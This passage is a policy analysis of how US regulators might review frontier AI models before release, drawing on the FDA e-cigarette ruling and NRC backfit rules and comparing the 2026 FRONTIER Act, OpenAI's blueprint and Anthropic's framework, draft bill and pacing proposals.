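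The companies argued that the FDA had told them they didn't need such studies and then rejected their applications for lacking them. They also said nobody had warned them to compare their flavours with tobacco. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed and called the refusals a "surprise switcheroo", according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments. It applied the "change-in-position" doctrine, which allows an agency to change an existing policy if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons, and considers whether people have seriously relied on the old policy. A court must first decide whether the agency changed its policy. According to The High Court Report's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the justices found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance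 on the type of scientific evidence, the comparison with tobacco flavours, and the type of device. The guidance was too ambiguous and had too many caveats to count as a commitment that the FDA had broken.

The Supreme Court also ruled on reliance when it considered the device question. The FDA had announced that it would act first against flavoured cartridges, and these companies sold liquids for refillable devices. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the ruling that a company's belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". An AI developer that expects officials to leave it alone because they have so far looked only at its competitors would be in much the same position.

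The FDA hadn't considered the companies' marketing plans, which described how they would keep their products away from teenagers. It argued that this made no difference because it had read and refused very similar plans from other companies. The Court clarified the test for such "harmless" errors and sent this one remaining question back to the Fifth Circuit, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025).

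### What an applicant with the wrong evidence can do

After this ruling, an applicant who claims unfair surprise must identify a clear statement that the agency later contradicted. Even then, the agency can defend the change by explaining it properly. If the applicant wins, a court will usually order a new decision, and the agency may refuse again for better reasons. Instead of suing, the applicant can collect the missing evidence and reapply, but it can't lawfully sell the product in the meantime.

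The ruling therefore gives agencies a reason to be vague, because an agency that makes few commitments is unlikely to contradict them. WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), by a group that supported the applicants, called the decision a setback. But if courts treated every tentative statement as a promise, agencies might stop giving early guidance. That would be worse for developers, who can use even incomplete guidance to plan a training run.

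The Exelon and e-cigarette decisions treat new interpretations differently. The NRC's staff couldn't impose a stricter reading of an old standard on a licensed plant without justifying it as a backfit. The FDA could wait until it decided the applications, after the companies had prepared their evidence, to settle what its vague guidance required. The nuclear approach protects companies better, but only because the NRC adopted a rule that covers interpretations.

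### A model trained for a cyber-only review

Suppose Congress makes AI review compulsory, and the agency publishes a list of risk domains that contains only cyber. A developer notifies the agency, spends $400 million on training, and plans to release its model on 1 June. On 1 May the agency adds biology to the list. The developer needs 12 weeks to run expert exercises and build filters, so it can't meet the new criterion until 24 July.

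This developer would have a better case under the change-in-position doctrine than the e-cigarette companies, because a published list containing only cyber is a clear statement, and adding biology would plainly change it. The agency would have to acknowledge the change, explain it, and consider the money the developer had spent. It could probably do so in a few pages, and the developer would still miss its release date. If the list had instead covered "national security risks", a phrase reportedly in the unpublished US framework, the agency could say that the list had always included biology.

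A backfit rule for AI would protect the developer more, provided the law fixed the criteria when the developer notified the agency. To add biology tests after that, the agency would have to show that they substantially increased public protection and were worth the delay. It could avoid both findings by declaring the tests necessary for adequate protection, and it probably would if an epidemic were possible. The developer would still get written reasons and, normally, a choice of how to comply. The developer could demand neither under the 2026 executive order, which creates no enforceable rights.

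The agency has four main ways to treat models that are nearly finished.

Applying new criteria immediately is the safest option because it keeps every untested model off the market, but it is also the least predictable for developers. The developer loses nearly eight weeks, and every other developer has to allow for a similar surprise in its own plans. Companies might also rush their biology tests to limit the delay, which would make the results less reliable.

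**A transition period** lets the developer release on time, but some models will go out without the new tests. Suppose six developers release models during a six-month transition, and one such model in 20 has a dangerous biological ability. The chance that at least one of the six does is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

Applying the new criterion immediately would delay all six models to catch, on average, 0.3 dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do in six months. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so it would make sense to apply the new criterion to open releases at once.

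Exempting models already trained gives their developers the most certainty, but leaves the danger in place for as long as people use the models. Old flood estimates matter so much for nuclear plants because the plants run for decades. Developers replace most AI models far sooner, so the exemption would reduce safety less if it ended with the next major training run. It should also end if smaller changes, such as new tools, add to the model's abilities.

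**Applying new criteria immediately only on a finding of urgent danger** leaves most release dates unchanged but lets the agency stop a release in exceptional cases. As under the backfit rule, officials could act first and publish their reasons afterwards, though an AI law should also set a deadline for the reasons and an expiry date for the restriction. A developer could make such an order less likely by testing for biological risks before it has to. But officials may lack the evidence for a finding of urgent danger even if a model is dangerous, because a cyber-only review doesn't require anyone to test for biological risks.

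The NRC's response to Fukushima suggests a way to fill that gap. The NRC can demand information from plant owners under a lower standard than it must meet to order a backfit, and it used this power to get the new flood estimates before deciding what owners had to change. An AI agency could require quick automated biology tests as soon as it added the domain, and give developers of closed models six months to meet the full criterion. In the example, the developer would run those tests in May and release on 1 June unless the results supported a finding of urgent danger.

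## Proposals for a US statute: who would set the list and who could change it

Congress has not passed a law for reviewing frontier models, but in the first half of June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of the House of Representatives each published a plan for one, and more followed in the autumn. All of them would add legal duties to the voluntary process in the executive order. They differ on which dangers to list, whether anyone could block a release, and whether an agency could add a danger later or would have to wait for Congress.

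### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would make CAISI a regulator. CAISI would leave its parent agency, get $100 million a year, and license the independent companies that audit developers (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as they do under California's law.

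Bullock, who works at LawAI, thinks the most valuable part is the power to write regulations. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks, and so could require more than California can. He says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

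The draft was less clear about what happens after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and provided the records might not have to act on the auditor's advice.

On 23 July the two sponsors, joined by two more members from each party, introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill keeps the licensed verifiers. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, it would add a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with California's casualty and damage figures. The advocacy group ARI said the bill was better than the draft but still needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves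 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

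### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would test for cyber and CBRN capabilities, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

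The law would also set a time limit for CAISI to evaluate each model. If CAISI missed the limit because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the limit is 60 days, each evaluation takes 30, and CAISI can run two at once. If six developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes four in time, and the other two can be released untested. Rivals often release models within weeks of each other, so this could easily happen.

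In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went through the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She points out that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, 30 more days would let CAISI finish all six. Developers would lose little predictability because they would still know the latest possible date.

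Khan's larger objection is that much of what the blueprint relies on does not exist yet. It never defines "severe risk", though the duties to evaluate models, the protection of whistleblowers and the developer's liability all depend on that term. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. She also expects a long argument over the meaning of "critical safety incident", because officials still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting them.

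OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Congress can do that in a sentence, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests. If the state laws were displaced before the tests were ready, developers could be under neither system for years. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal version is working.

### Anthropic's four risks

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups without a product, which the state laws largely do not cover.

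Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a risk report, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of it.

The framework gives legislators a choice of ways to block a model. In one version, an agency could act only on four specific violations:

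- the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from one of the four risks, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go through a court and bar it from relying on its own view of the risk. Developers would get a fast appeal, and the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike.

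Three of the four violations are easy for a developer to avoid, because they concern whether the work was done properly. The last depends on what the evaluator thinks "significant" means, so the choice of evaluator can strongly affect the result. Suppose three qualified firms would flag the same borderline model with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 10%. A firm picked at random would flag it about 37% of the time, but a developer could reduce that to 10% by choosing the third firm. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases.

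### From a registered evaluator to a federal judge

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text has no sponsor or bill number and that its findings section is empty. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but it differs from them in several important ways.

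Under the draft, a model could come off the market in four steps:

1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department assesses the developer's models, which has to happen every 180 days. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
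3. Commerce takes its own case to the federal district court in Washington.
4. The judge decides whether to suspend the model, at first for 45 days.

Under the draft, the risk must be "foreseeable and imminent" and reach the same casualty or damage figures as in California. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). That list leaves out automated research, the fourth risk in June. Hashim writes that the draft addresses it elsewhere, and praises those provisions and the security rules (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

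His main criticism is that the draft makes a dangerous model very hard to stop. The judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves, so the draft wouldn't prevent the evaluator shopping that Anthropic had warned about.

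The word "imminent" may be the biggest obstacle. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the attack might still be a year away, and nobody may know who is planning it. Commerce could show that the model is dangerous but struggle to show that any particular disaster is about to happen. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026) observes that no publicly known AI incident would have met all the conditions. The draft would be very predictable for developers, largely because the government could hardly ever use it.

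Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the company would rewrite the wording on state laws, and he thought it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds.

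Mowshowitz wants the opposite order, in which officials take the model down first and the developer can then quickly challenge them in court. A mistaken takedown would lose the developer some weeks of sales, whereas the harm from a dangerous model may be permanent if a judge takes too long. That argument is strong for a short suspension but weaker for one without an end date, because a company could lose its customers before it got a hearing.

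The draft might not have prevented the June restrictions on Anthropic. It bars every other department, agency or office from suspending a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, and the Commerce Department, which issued the letter about Fable 5, runs those controls. If Commerce kept that power, it could send another letter without going to the judge.

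### Amodei's five principles

By November Anthropic's chief executive was asking for considerably more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives what he calls an early outline of legislation, based on five principles:

- risk assessment requirements;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

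Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training, and would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh describes the plan's federal rules as a minimum standard.

Unlike a list of dangers, a waiting period doesn't require anyone to prove that the model can help with a weapon, and a developer can plan for the delay. But someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one. Anthropic has found its own threshold for automated research hard to apply, and a legal threshold would need a test that two companies could run with the same result.

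Anthropic supported a list of four risks in June, circulated a draft bill with three grounds for blocking a model in the autumn, and proposed a speed limit in November. The changes are understandable, because a draft bill is a compromise and the technology was moving fast. But they suggest that a list written into law at any of those points would soon have looked out of date to the people who proposed it.

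### The proposals side by side

| | Obernolte and Trahan | OpenAI blueprint | Anthropic framework, June | Anthropic draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | The most capable models, with no figure given | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Over 10^25 FLOP, with a $500 million revenue test |
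| Risk domains | Catastrophic risk, defined by casualties and damage | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, misalignment, self-improvement | Biological weapons, cyber, loss of control, automated research | To block a model: biological weapons, cyber, loss of control |
| Decision threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk | None that stops a release | Significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage figure |
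| Who tests | Licensed verifiers | CAISI, plus assessors it certifies | The developer and an independent evaluator | Registered evaluators that certify themselves |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The developer | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge |
| Who can revise the criteria | CAISI and Commerce, by regulation, for audits and disclosures | CAISI, for test methods | An agency reviews coverage every year | Congress |

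The last two rows matter most to a developer that disagrees with a decision. The October draft requires the government to sue, and the model stays available until the judge rules. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power lets the secretary act first, and the developer would presumably have to sue. OpenAI's plan gives a developer nothing to appeal, although the developer might want to correct a mistaken CAISI finding before having to publish it.

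### A list fixed by Congress or by an agency

The October draft would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model, according to Hashim. Only Congress could change the rules. This would help developers. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, a company would know all the grounds for taking its model off the market under the new law, and an administration that disliked the company couldn't add another.

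The drawback of a list set by statute is that it would be slow to adopt and change. Amodei wrote in June that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", as Axios reported. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, and it has made little progress since. An amendment adding one danger would be shorter, but it would need the same votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

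A list that is slow to change is more dangerous if federal law also preempts, or overrides, state laws, because states then can't fill the gaps. The original Obernolte and Trahan draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considers that phrase too broad and says the bill would do more harm than good as written, though he would accept replacing state frontier safety laws with equivalent federal ones. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a system that can evolve.

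An agency can move faster, but developers and politicians can put pressure on it. Khan warns that an "adaptive" institution also has discretion and is continuously open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, usually the developers. Bullock notes that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, so his department might leave a danger off the list even if its own scientists wanted to add it.

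Under existing US administrative law, an agency that changes a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint for leaving out this procedure, because open consultation makes regulatory capture harder and lets companies plan. The procedure would slow the agency down, but the agency would probably still act faster than Congress.

A general power to write regulations may not be enough to let an agency add risk domains, though. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI make any rules "reasonably necessary" to run the audit system. If CAISI used that clause to add a domain, a developer could argue in court that Congress never gave it so much power. Bullock says courts have become sceptical of such broad readings. Congress would do better to state explicitly that the agency may add domains, and what it must show first.

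Anthropic's June framework comes close to such a rule, but it does not explain who would change the four risks, which are expected to change over time. It calls for an agency to review, at least once a year, the criteria that determine which developers are covered, with input from industry, academia and civil society. It also calls for safeguards against too much discretion.

A sensible statute could define catastrophic harm and set the first list of domains, then let the agency add a domain by published rule with several months' notice. In an emergency, the agency could add one immediately, but the addition would lapse after, say, six months unless the agency completed the ordinary procedure. Removing a domain could require a vote in Congress. That would prevent the agency from dropping a domain under pressure, but the list would tend to grow.

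### A danger outside the list

Chemical weapons are not among Anthropic's four risks or the three grounds in its draft bill, although they are a familiar danger and California's law covers them. If an evaluator testing a new model for biological risk found that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, that danger would be on neither list.

Under the June framework, the developer would have had no duty to test for this. The evaluator could publish its concern, because the framework says evaluators should generally be free to do so. But if legislators had limited the agency to the four violations, it couldn't act, since the risk falls outside the listed categories. The framework also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which includes chemical weapons. If someone used the model in an attack that killed enough people, the developer would have to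 report the incident within 15 days, even though the agency might have had no power to act on the risk beforehand.

The judge could not suspend the model on these facts under the October draft. According to Hashim, state legislatures and courts couldn't suspend it on catastrophic-risk grounds either. Officials who thought the danger was urgent would probably turn to export controls again, and the developer would be in the same position as Anthropic was in June.

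OpenAI's plan covers chemical weapons, so CAISI would look for the problem and the developer would have to publish the findings, but it could still release the model. The FRONTIER Act might handle this case best because the secretary's emergency power depends on the size of the harm, though the developer's lawyer would surely dispute whether the harm was imminent.

Suppose a model is extraordinarily good at changing how people vote. None of the four proposals lists manipulation, and a definition based on injury or property damage might not cover a stolen election. Only a power to add domains would cover this risk, though Congress might reasonably decide that it doesn't want a federal agency judging political persuasion at all.

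One alternative has no list. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system in which the government assesses the total risk from each company and sets a limit, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. Any dangerous ability would count towards the total, including one that nobody had thought of when the law passed. The limit sounds precise, and over a year it would allow a risk of up to

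1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

But the post accepts that such assessments are subjective. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.5% and another at 3%, the company could not know beforehand whether it would be allowed to continue. This approach deals best with unknown dangers but is the hardest for a developer to predict.

Embedded evaluators, the third of Amodei's principles, would help under any of these systems. An evaluator with almost as much access as an employee might notice the nerve agent problem months before a formal test. The law would still have to specify which official the evaluator should tell and what that official could do about a danger that isn't on the list.

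### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics have long accused AI companies of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping the rules to suit themselves. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huxiu argues that the October draft would reassure its investors while raising the cost of entry for newcomers.

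The cost argument has some force, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If evaluators, reports and security cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier, and says nobody can tell how much they would cost until the law sets the threshold and specifies who pays.

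Supporters can reply that the thresholds in Anthropic's framework exempt nearly all developers. By Huxiu's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would meet them, so for now the requirements would apply only to incumbents. The framework also suggests penalties that scale with global revenue, and public or pooled funding for evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture.

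The reply is convincing about small companies but less so about the sixth company to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost just as it began to compete. Congress could phase in the duties over a year or two for new entrants, but their models can be as dangerous as any others. Paying for new entrants' first evaluations would be safer than exempting them.

A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making models hard to block after two of its own were unavailable for weeks, but it may still be right that a court should be involved. Legislators can ask whether they would want each clause if one of Anthropic's rivals had proposed it.

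Regulatory capture may be most likely to occur in the design of the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using figures they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines that benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording. She would let the companies contribute because government needs their expertise, but the agency would publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say. She adds that the government could run the assessments itself instead of building a private industry to do it, since there are only about five frontier developers.
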